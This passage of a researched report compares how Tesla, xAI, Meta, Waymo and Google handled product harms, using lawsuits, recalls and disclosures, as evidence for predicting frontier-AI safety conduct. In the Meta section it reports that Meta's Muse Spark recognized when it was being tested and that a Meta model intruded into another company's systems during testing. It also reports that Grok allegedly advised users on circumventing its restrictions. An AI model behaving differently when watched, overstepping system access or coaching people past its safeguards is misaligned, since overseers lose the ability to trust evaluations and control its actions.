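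Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and xAI on November 23, 2026, under their consumer protection laws. Both states allege that the companies knowingly offered Grok without necessary safeguards while presenting it as safe. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, says the companies removed standard protections and marketed a "spicy mode" to win users for a "lagging product." The complaint alleges that the weak safeguards were intentional.

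Virginia also accuses X of making false or misleading statements in January about its new restrictions. It alleges that users could still create the images through Grok's separate app and website, and that the companies were slow to respond when users openly traded prompts for evading the limits. According to The Record, the lawsuits also allege that Grok "even advises users how to circumvent" its own restrictions.

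xAI, which had by then changed its name to SpaceX Super Intelligence, said that sexual content involving minors was "abhorrent" and had no place on X or in Grok. It said it had acted promptly to tighten its protections after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it suspends accounts or notifies the police where appropriate, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. No court has ruled on the states' claims. Both complaints draw heavily on news investigations, so they add little independent evidence to what journalists had already reported.

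Like Tesla, xAI defends itself by blaming users, who often did behave badly. Someone who asks Grok to undress a classmate is much more culpable than a driver who reaches for a dropped phone. But the developer decides how easily the product can be misused. NHTSA blamed Autopilot's design for "foreseeable misuse," and the states are making a similar argument about Grok.

Part of Virginia's evidence comes from system prompts that xAI published. In them, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. Those instructions may have had an innocent purpose, such as preventing Grok from refusing harmless requests about adult women, but they would also make Grok more likely to accept dangerous requests. The plaintiffs in the *Benavides* case had to recover Tesla's crash file from the car's computer, whereas Virginia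 could quote a document that xAI had released. The lawsuit gives xAI a reason to publish less in future.

xAI's dealings with governments are mixed. It has expanded an agreement that lets the US government test its models before release, an example of the cooperation that critics of frontier labs usually ask for. In France, by contrast, Musk ignored a summons in April from prosecutors who were investigating X over allegations that included complicity in spreading child sexual abuse material. The refusal concerns Musk personally, and it is better evidence about him than about the engineers who work with government testers.

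### What SpaceX told investors

In May 2026, shortly before SpaceX published its prospectus, a group of critics wrote to prospective investors about "unpriced risks" at xAI. The signatories included Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI employees Steven Adler and Page Hedley, along with Encode AI, The Midas Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. They cited the image scandal, an incident in which Grok brought up "white genocide" unprompted, and the reported size of the safety team. According to WIRED, at least 37 US attorneys general had already written to xAI demanding better protection for women and children.

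The critics asked SpaceX to disclose whether xAI would keep developing frontier models and, if so, to publish a plan for safety and governance. xAI's plans had become less clear after SpaceX agreed to sell much of its computing capacity to Anthropic. The critics argued mainly on financial grounds, saying that a company that has spent too little on safety may have to spend much more later or pay for the consequences through lawsuits.

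Hedley told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices of the frontier developers "nearly across the board." That is an advocate's judgment, and both founders once worked for OpenAI, a competitor, although Hedley left in 2019 and Adler in 2024. The letter was more measured: it credited xAI with the agreement on government testing and said that the company's record had not "foreclosed a better future."

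SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carried heightened risks, including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery." It reported investigations and proposed class actions over sexualized images. It also disclosed an Irish privacy inquiry and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into how xAI and other companies had tested chatbots that act as companions to children, and acknowledged that it had previously lost access to some markets.

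In these warnings, SpaceX told investors that some of the risk came from features it had chosen to offer, which is hard to reconcile with a defense that rests entirely on blaming bad actors. But the warnings do not prove Virginia's claim that the company intended the harm. SpaceX wrote them after the scandal, so they cannot show what anyone at xAI foresaw in December. They are also poor evidence of candor, because US securities law requires companies to disclose such risks. The May letter did not prompt all of them, since Reuters had already seen warnings about the image investigations in an April version of the prospectus.

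The money SpaceX has set aside for lawsuits doesn't measure the harm either. In August 2026 the company reported $354 million for probable losses, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). Its legal disputes involve privacy and patents as well as Grok's images, according to Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026). The figure also predates the suits by Virginia and Oregon. Virginia is asking for $2,500 per willful violation, so 100,000 such violations would cost $250 million.

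SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds and owns no SpaceX stock, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX's prospectus omitted the departure of most of xAI's co-founders between February and late March 2026. It also objected that SpaceX left out a post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up," according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

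After the departures, xAI's 2025 record is a weaker predictor of its future conduct if that year's problems came from the founding team, but nearly as good a predictor as before if they came from Musk. xAI's conduct since March 2026 should help to separate these explanations, but the evidence so far is thin. The June framework is more thorough in some ways and harder to check in others, and the reports of surviving images may partly reflect the earlier team's decisions.

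### How much of the resemblance is real

Tesla and xAI resemble each other most closely in Musk's public claims. His statement that Full Self-Driving "can operate in all conditions" and his remark about "literally zero" images both gave a more reassuring impression than the evidence supported. Because Musk made both claims, the comparison doesn't depend on any theory about how culture spreads between companies. These claims are a good reason to look for independent evidence whenever Musk says an xAI model is safe.

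The incomplete remedies and the blaming of users are weaker evidence of Musk's influence. Many companies try the cheapest fix first, and most defendants blame somebody else. To attribute these habits to Tesla, one would have to show that xAI has them to an unusual degree. The prediction about disclosure was partly wrong. xAI was slow to release safety tests, but it did publish system prompts, which Tesla's record gave no reason to expect.

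xAI's circumstances could explain much of the rest. It entered the market late and was trying to catch up with larger competitors, which would tempt any leader to release models early and allow content that others refuse. Virginia relies on this motive in its complaint when it describes Grok as a lagging product. The dates of the two frameworks also suggest that xAI responds to legal deadlines, as companies under other leaders do.

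Some of the apparent pattern reflects which incidents people notice. Musk's companies attract unusual press attention, and journalists who know Tesla's history will notice a similar story at xAI sooner than a different one. Grok also posts its answers publicly on X, whereas most chatbots make their mistakes in private conversations. Hedley argues that xAI has had far more safety incidents than its market share would suggest. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that Grok's AI features had 117 million monthly users in March 2026, while ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. Hedley's comparison is striking given those figures, but it includes only the incidents that somebody noticed, and Grok's are the easiest to notice.

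Extra press attention cannot explain why Grok produced the images, however. Virginia alleges that most major developers had designed their products to prevent this kind of abuse, so xAI's weak safeguards were a real failure. Tesla's record adds a modest reason to expect more failures of this kind, especially where a safeguard would make Grok less popular. It is almost no help in judging whether xAI's tests for biological weapons or loss of control are any good, because Tesla never had to run similar tests.

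## Meta: harm from recommendation systems and the safety of its frontier models

Meta is a simpler case than Tesla and xAI, which are separate companies with the same leader. Meta both runs Instagram and develops the Muse language models, under one chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. If a company's way of handling defects carries over from one product to another, it should be easier to see here.

### What the plaintiffs called defective

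Thousands of families, school districts and states have sued Meta over harm to young people. Section 230, a US law, generally shields internet companies from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs challenged Instagram's design instead. Lawyers in the Los Angeles case argued that endless scrolling, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters made it a "digital casino," according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

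The alleged defect is that several features are too effective at keeping children using the platform. An endless feed has no natural stopping point, and autoplay starts the next video before the user chooses to watch it. Notifications bring back users who have left, and visible "like" counts give teenagers a reason to keep checking how others respond to them.

New Mexico also complained about Instagram's recommendations. The software predicts which accounts a user will engage with, and those predictions can lead a sexual predator to children. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that because the product was so good at matching people with their interests, it would also match an adult interested in little girls with little girls.

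### What Meta's own research found

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites several dated internal documents from Meta.

| Date | Document | Content |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Study of inappropriate contact with children | Teenagers were 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" |
| May 2020 | Presentation on teenagers | Approval keeps teenagers coming back; fewer notifications lead to less time on the app |
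| October 2020 | Staff chat | An employee blamed one recommendation feature for 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors |
| August 2022 | Presentation on late-night use | 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use, and 7.4% used it when most people sleep |
| June 2023 | Research on young users' well-being | The youngest users were the most likely to feel that the app interfered with their lives |

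New Mexico averaged about 180,000 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 between 2018 and 2024. If 18.3 percent of them had the same signs of problematic use, that would be roughly 33,000 teenagers.

Some of Meta's research had already become public in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked slides including a finding that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such problems, and that on most other issues, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. That was a reasonable correction, though Meta published its annotated slides only after the leak.

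Meta acted on some of these warnings. In July 2021 it began making new accounts private by default for users under 16 and making it harder for suspicious adults to find them. It introduced Teen Accounts, with broader automatic protections, in 2024, five years after the study of groomers. Instagram tested hiding like counts in 2019 and made hiding them optional in 2021, saying the tests had shown little effect on how people felt. Meta didn't agree to hide them from teenagers by default until a 2026 legal settlement.

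Meta accuses New Mexico of "cherry picking select documents," and the objection has some merit. Lawyers choose the most damaging pages from a huge number, and a company that never studied its users would have had no such pages to produce. Meta deserves credit for asking whether Instagram was harming teenagers. The complaint concerns how long Meta took to change the product in response to some of its findings, and what it told the public in the meantime.

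### The two verdicts

A jury in Santa Fe, New Mexico, returned the first verdict on March 24, 2026. It found that Meta had willfully misled consumers about safety and taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience. According to Newsday (2026), jurors considered statements by Zuckerberg, Instagram head Adam Mosseri, and Meta's head of safety, Antigone Davis. New Mexico argued that these assurances conflicted with research Meta had kept secret.

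Jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 had used Meta's platforms for lack of a proper warning about the risks. They settled on 37,500 violations under each of two legal claims and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million. The state had counted every teenage user and asked for more than $2 billion, according to *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability* (Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift, 2026). One juror described the jury's number as a compromise, so it doesn't measure how many teenagers Meta misled.

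Meta's lawyer, Kevin Huff, told the jury that the state had to prove Meta lied intentionally and that its spending on safety was strong evidence against this. Meta also said it discloses risks and admits that some harmful material gets past its safeguards. The jury deliberated for about a day and rejected that defense.

The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a lawsuit by a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley. She said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine or eleven (news reports differ), and that compulsive use had worsened her mental health. The jury decided both companies knew their platforms were dangerous or likely to be dangerous to minors, and had failed to warn of the danger. The judge told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen.

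Jurors awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages after finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. They assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta ($4.2 million) and 30 percent to YouTube ($1.8 million). Ten of the twelve jurors consistently sided with Kaley, according to Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*. California requires nine votes in a civil case.

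YouTube argued that it is a streaming service, closer to television than to social media. According to its data, Kaley had watched Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos, for an average of about one minute a day. Meta pointed to abuse and turmoil in her home, and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. Questioned about internal memos, including one about attracting children before their teens, Zuckerberg said the safety of young users had always been a priority.

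The New Mexico verdict is more useful for judging Meta's promises because it directly concerned the company's statements. The Los Angeles verdict, which concerned one person's injuries and a failure to warn, is more useful for judging design choices, both Meta's and YouTube's.

### The disputed science

Meta insists that no scientific evidence proves that social media causes mental illness in teenagers. The trends in New Mexico are alarming but can't show whether it does. The share of young people there with major depressive episodes more than doubled between 2013–14 and 2022–23. But the rate had been climbing since 2009, before Instagram existed, and it rose across the United States. Teenagers who are already depressed may also use their phones more, which would produce a correlation even if the apps did no harm.

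Judge Bryan Biedscheid, who presided over the New Mexico case, accepted that genes, family, poverty and violence affect young people's mental health, but still found that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause" of the state's crisis, as Tech Policy Press reports. That was enough for legal liability. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that he applied an old principle of injury law, under which someone who harms an unusually fragile person is still responsible for the harm. The Los Angeles jury similarly had to decide whether social media was a substantial factor in Kaley's suffering, which is a much lower standard than proving it was the main one.

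Meta's response to warnings can be judged separately from the average effect of social media, and Meta may well be right that its critics overstate that effect. In 2022 its own researchers classed nearly a fifth of teenage users as showing signs of problematic use. A careful company would have acted on such a finding before scientists agreed about causes. Developers of frontier models will face the same choice, because they will probably have to decide how to respond to a catastrophic risk before they have conclusive proof of it.

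### Appeals, settlements and remedies

Meta is contesting both verdicts. A Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the $6 million award (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta filed a notice of appeal in July (Jamaica Gleaner, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). YouTube is also challenging the Los Angeles verdict (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026).

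In August Biedscheid ruled on the second phase of the New Mexico case, which he heard without a jury. He ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, and add warnings, chatbot restrictions and better age checks. He did not restrict autoplay or endless scrolling because that would have put Meta at a disadvantage to competitors that also use them. The order sets no deadline for the new features, and Meta said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

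A federal trial opened in Oakland, California, that same month. Four states were the first of 29 to try their consumer protection claims, according to *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026). Eight days later, Meta settled with nearly every state. The judge signed the agreement on August 26 and gave Meta six months to change its products (PPC Land, 2026).

Under the settlement, teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and are blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also mute most notifications during school hours and hide like counts. An independent auditor will check compliance every year for five years and report to the states. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that a court order will forbid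 further misleading statements about the company's safety features.

These terms are in some ways stricter than Biedscheid's, since two hours a day is about 60 hours a month. But direct messages are exempt from the time limits, and recommendations stay on unless a teenager or parent chooses a feed without them. Florida refused to join because its attorney general considered the payments too small, according to the Free Speech Center. Nobody knows yet whether the changes work, because Meta has until late February 2027 to make them.

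Meta (2026) puts the total payment at about $18 billion over ten years, slightly more than the figure in the court papers. Meta will pay roughly 30 percent of this only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. Two of the limits on teenagers also become stricter if competitors join. Meta argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. That is plausible, and the conditions also protect Meta's share of teenagers' attention. Meta may well tie its safeguards to those of its rivals in frontier AI too, where the competition is at least as intense.

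The settlement is financially more serious for Meta than the verdicts were. The $375 million penalty was about 0.025 percent of Meta's $1.5 trillion market value, and its shares rose after the verdict. The settlement is closer to 1.2 percent. If Lund and Sarin are right that fines are often too small to deter large companies, the settlement is more likely than the jury's penalty to change Meta's behavior.

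Meta has also settled individual cases before a verdict. In October it settled with both teenagers in the second Los Angeles trial, one of them after jury selection had begun, leaving Snap as the only defendant. YouTube had settled with them earlier, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies. A settlement keeps more testimony and internal documents from coming out in court, though it isn't an admission.

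In a separate New Mexico case with a far larger penalty, a jury found that Meta had willfully misled Facebook users 43,899,720 times about matters such as privacy, misinformation and hate speech, according to *No corporation is too powerful* (Hendricks, 2026). In October the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, reduced from $219 billion. Meta has a strong basis for seeking a further reduction on appeal, according to *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026). Two New Mexico juries have now found that Meta made deceptive statements to the public.

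### Chatbots for teenagers

Meta's chatbots overlap with both its record on recommendation systems and its record on frontier models. They run on Meta's language models, but they reach teenagers through Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, and they raise the same question as the recommendation systems about how much engagement with a child is too much.

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rulebook that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the passages mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them. It then said it would train its chatbots to avoid such conversations with teenagers and not to discuss suicide or self-harm with them.

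In January 2026, Reuters reported on New Mexico court filings that suggest Meta's child safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots about two years earlier. New Mexico accused Zuckerberg of rejecting stronger safeguards. Meta answered that Zuckerberg had wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and that the state was again quoting selectively. That month, shortly before the trial, Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters, but not to its general assistant.

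This sequence closely resembles the history of Instagram, though it took much less time. In both cases, staff raised a concern, and the product changed substantially only after a journalist or a court became involved. Biedscheid included chatbots among the harms in his findings, citing an expert on how adults and adolescents can use them for sexualized exchanges. Neither Meta's nor California's summary of the national settlement mentions chatbots.

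### From open Llama to closed Muse

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, as it had promised in Seoul. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta started from catastrophic outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network, and worked back to what a model would have to do to bring one about. If a model would "uniquely enable" such an outcome and Meta could not reduce the risk, the company would stop development. If a model gave significant help but not enough to carry out the attack, Meta would not release it.

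The word "uniquely" gives Meta considerable latitude. Once a rival has released a model that can plan an attack, Meta could argue that its own equally capable model enables nothing new. Each company could make the same argument by pointing to the others' models.

The framework mattered more at Meta than at most labs because Meta released the weights (the numbers that make a model work) of its Llama models. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take them back. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that openness made AI safer by letting more people examine it. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

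Meta introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model, although it said it hoped to open future versions. Safety may have been part of the reason, and so may money, since Meta spends heavily on its models and would have less to sell if competitors could copy them for free. Meta can now repair a safeguard after release, which it could not reliably do with Llama, but outside researchers now need Meta's permission to inspect the model.

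When it launched Muse Spark, Meta replaced its framework with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which added loss of control to the risks the company assesses. Meta also introduced Safety & Preparedness Reports, which are meant to explain test results and the reasons for a release. It concluded that Muse Spark was within its safety margins.

Meta also disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had found that Muse Spark recognized when it was being tested more often than any other model the group had examined. A model that behaves well because it has noticed a test may behave worse in ordinary use, so this finding makes the reassuring test results reported with it less reliable. Meta said the problem needed more research but was not a reason to delay the release.

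### The prediction against the five questions

Meta's earlier record suggests that it will be slow to act on internal warnings when changing a product would reduce engagement. Its handling of chatbots fits this pattern well. Muse Spark is weaker evidence. Meta released the model despite a warning, but other developers have also released models that could tell when they were being tested, and Meta may have been right that the effect was small. Meta apparently has not yet described a case in which it held back a model because of a dangerous test result.

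The prediction is least accurate on disclosure. Much of what outsiders know about Instagram's effects on teenagers came from Haugen's leak or from lawsuits. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that the states relied heavily on internal research they had obtained through the courts. By contrast, when Meta released Muse Spark, it published an outside evaluator's unflattering finding. The report containing the finding was by then mandatory, but Meta could probably have described the finding much more vaguely.

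There is little evidence for judging Meta's remedies. The effect of its newest protections for teenagers is unknown, and few outsiders can test the safeguards on Muse over time. But a Meta model intruded into another company's systems during testing, which suggests that at least one of Meta's precautions failed.

The accuracy of Meta's claims deserves the most suspicion. The New Mexico verdicts are one reason, and the launch of Llama 4 is another. In April 2025 Meta advertised the model with a high score on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not to the model the public could download. Meta had noted that the version was experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer. The episode was about performance rather than danger and was minor next to the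 claims about children, but it shows that the problem isn't confined to Instagram.

Meta has treated regulators consistently across its products. It fought the states for almost three years before settling, much as it eventually settled lawsuits over facial recognition. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. The refusal removed one way for outsiders to hold Meta to its commitments, though refusing a voluntary code is lawful and arguably more honest for a company that doubts it can comply.

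### How much better documents should count for

Meta rose in a mid-2026 ranking of AI developers' safety practices, contrary to what its record on Instagram would suggest. Such rankings draw largely on what companies publish. New Mexico's case was about Meta publishing reassuring statements while its own research was less reassuring, so it is reasonable to question how much weight its new documents deserve.

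Suppose an observer thinks Meta is equally likely to be careful or careless with frontier risks. If 90 percent of careful companies and 60 percent of careless ones would publish a strong framework, seeing one should raise the observer's confidence that Meta is careful from 50 to 60 percent. Now suppose Meta's history shows that it is good at producing such documents whatever happens inside the company, so that a careless Meta would publish one 80 percent of the time. Confidence then rises only to about 53 percent. These percentages are invented, but Meta's earlier record does make a polished policy weaker evidence of change, in addition to lowering initial trust in the company.

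By the same reasoning, statements that a careless company would be reluctant to make are better evidence. Apollo's finding is an example, because it gave critics a reason to doubt Meta's other results. A careless company could easily promise to assess loss of control, because the promise would hardly constrain it until an assessment went badly. The Instagram settlement is better than either, because it provides for an auditor who has access to internal information and can report concerns to the states. Meta is not publicly known to have accepted a comparable arrangement for Muse.

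California's SB 53 has moved the law somewhat closer to New Mexico's approach by forbidding developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But to enforce that ban, California would first have to learn what the company knew, which took more than two years of litigation in the New Mexico case.

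## Google and Waymo: different records under one parent

Meta runs its feeds and its language models under one chief executive. Alphabet is a looser group that owns Waymo, which operates robotaxis, and Google, which contains YouTube and Google DeepMind, the lab that develops the Gemini models. Waymo has its own management and outside investors, whereas YouTube and DeepMind both answer to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who also heads Alphabet. If conduct depends on management, DeepMind should handle risks much as YouTube does, and Waymo's record should be a poor guide to how DeepMind will act.

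### 697 crash reports against 18

Tesla's robotaxi service and Waymo report crashes under the same federal order. Noah Washington, a journalist at Torque News, found that Waymo had filed 697 reports with full narratives, while Tesla had filed 18, all with the narrative redacted. Waymo's narratives are often longer than 200 words and describe each vehicle's maneuvers, the weather and whether passengers wore seat belts.

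As Washington points out, Waymo has a selfish reason to publish its crash narratives. When a human driver runs a red light and hits a robotaxi, the narrative shows that Waymo was not at fault. But Waymo could have asked to redact only the narratives that made it look bad, and it apparently did not.

The number of crash reports a company files depends on how far its cars drive, how often they crash per mile, and what share of the crashes the company detects and reports. Waymo's total is almost 39 times Tesla's, but this does not show that its cars are 39 times as dangerous. Suppose two fleets each crash ten times per million miles. One drives 50 million miles and reports every crash, so it files 500 reports. The other drives two million miles and misses half of its crashes, so it files ten. The first fleet files 50 times as many reports even though its cars are just as safe and its reporting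 is more complete.

Comparing crashes per mile accounts for differences in distance driven. In February 2026, Gioino counted 14 Tesla robotaxi crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or about 17.5 per million (*By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*). Waymo's 697 reports would give the same rate if its cars had driven about 40 million miles in the period the reports cover. They almost certainly drove much further. Waymo's published total rose from about 127 million miles through September 2025 to 170.7 million by the end of December, an increase of more than 43 million in three months, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

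Waymo's crash rate was therefore probably lower than Tesla's, but by how much is unclear. Tesla had only 14 crashes, so allowing for chance alone, its true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 29 per million miles. The two fleets also drive in different places, and the totals include crashes that the robotaxi did nothing to cause. In one Tesla crash, the car was stationary when it and a bus collided. A fair comparison would use crashes of the same severity on similar roads and separate those in which the robotaxi was at fault, which outsiders can't do for Tesla without the crash narratives.

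A comparison within one city avoids some of these problems. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports crashes per million miles in San Francisco for human Uber drivers, Waymo, and Cruise, a rival robotaxi company that has since closed. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than the human drivers, and Cruise's crashed much more often. Waymo had driven only about a million driverless miles there and Cruise about three quarters of a million, so these were early results.

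### What Waymo's safety studies measure

Waymo's researchers have published several comparisons of its cars with human drivers. These comparisons are difficult mainly because Waymo must report even minor crashes, while people often don't call the police after a small collision. Without a correction, human drivers would look safer than they are.

Kusano and colleagues (2024) corrected for this and for vehicle and road type in a study of 7.1 million driverless miles. They found 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than in the human benchmark and 80 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury. A later study of 56.7 million miles sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

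Another study used insurance claims, which don't depend on whether anyone called the police. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent when the comparison was limited to drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. This second comparison addresses the objection to Tesla's statistics, which compared its cars with an older national fleet. Liability claims leave out many crashes in which the other driver was plainly at fault, so the study measures only the harm Waymo may have to pay for.

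These studies are much better than anything Tesla has published about Full Self-Driving, but Waymo's staff chose the benchmarks and corrections, and Waymo holds the mileage data. Human drivers in the United States kill a little more than one person per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to cause two or three deaths over the 200 million miles Waymo had driven by February 2026, which is too few for a useful comparison of fatal crashes. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*, argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. That seems fair for deaths but too skeptical about injuries, where the reductions are large and appear in both crash and insurance data.

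Company statements can also go further than the studies. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its peer-reviewed model showed that a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour, faster than its car did, according to Education Week (2026). That comparison assumes the human would have been driving at the same speed as the car before braking, so it doesn't address NHTSA's question of whether the car should have been driving more cautiously near a school at drop-off time.

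### Recalls for school buses, closed lanes and police signals

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still have a serious defect that hasn't hurt anyone yet. Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, and most of its recent recalls involve situations where a human driver would recognize that the normal rules had changed.

| Recall | Problem | Vehicles | Remedy | Result so far |
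|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software update completed on November 17, 2025 | Most incidents NHTSA counted came after the update |
| June 2026 | Entering closed ramps and freeway construction zones | Nearly 3,900 | Restrictions and other corrective action | Similar incidents returned by October |
| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving; permanent fix unfinished | Too early to judge |
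| November 2026 | Failing to follow manual traffic control | 4,488 | Software update completed on November 6 | Too early to judge |

NHTSA began investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed one going around a bus while children were getting off. The software could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. Waymo finished updating its cars a month after the investigation opened and said it believed they now handled these situations better than human drivers. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that November, after Waymo had told it about software changes, and asked the company to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

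Waymo's school bus violations continued, and the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route. The Austin school district documented 19 violations in all. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

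On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate. Most incidents came after the fix, but the later period may be longer and Waymo's fleet has grown, so the cars did not necessarily get worse. Still, Waymo had presented the update as the solution, and it did not solve the problem at first.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March." This is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because a citation requires somebody to record the violation and issue a ticket, and few school buses run in the summer. A monthly count of all known incidents would be better, but NHTSA's public summary marks the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo is open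 about crashes but apparently not about these figures.

The freeway recalls are worse for Waymo because the company had already tried to fix the same problem. In April and May 2026, its robotaxis drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving and issued a recall in June, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. It later resumed freeway driving. Eight more incidents in closed lanes followed between October 1 and November 6, then three on November 9, when cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, California. Nobody was hurt, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

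Around the same time, a Waymo tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company from the state's freeways starting November 11, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety." KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, which the order did not require. But it had kept driving on freeways through the eight earlier incidents. Waymo may have learned of some of these late, but because it owns and monitors every car, it has less excuse for that than a company that sells its cars.

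The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection. The car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). San Francisco's fire department had already complained in 2023 that Waymo and Cruise cars were getting in the way of its crews.

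Waymo acted far more quickly than Tesla did over Autopilot, and it filed recalls for software fixes of the kind Tesla sometimes released as ordinary updates. Its task was easier because it owns its fleet and no customer objects when a car waits longer for a school bus. But Waymo filed the school bus recall on December 10, more than three weeks after it had finished the update. That missed the five-day deadline unless Waymo decided only later that the fault was a safety defect. Its fixes also have a mediocre record, because one of the two older ones in the table did not prevent a recurrence and NHTSA doubts that the other worked.

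### YouTube's answers to its critics

Researchers and former employees complained for years that YouTube's recommendation software led viewers toward conspiracy theories and extreme material. In January 2019 YouTube said it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. That December it reported that Americans were spending 70 percent less time watching such videos when they were recommended from channels the viewers didn't subscribe to. The change was real and probably reduced viewing time on YouTube somewhat. But outsiders could not check the figure, because YouTube decided which videos counted and held the data.

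The Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns on internet policy, tested YouTube's buttons for rejecting recommendations. In 2022 it reported that clicking "dislike" prevented only 12 percent of unwanted recommendations, and that even asking YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented only 43 percent. YouTube replied that Mozilla had misunderstood the controls, which are not meant to block whole topics. That may be true, but a viewer could easily expect "dislike" to block more than it does.

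YouTube argued in the Los Angeles trial that it is a streaming service, not social media. The argument has some merit, since many people watch YouTube on a television and never post anything, but autoplay and an endless feed of short videos work the same way whatever the service is called.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Seoul commitments

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card and published one about three weeks later. An AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after its release*).

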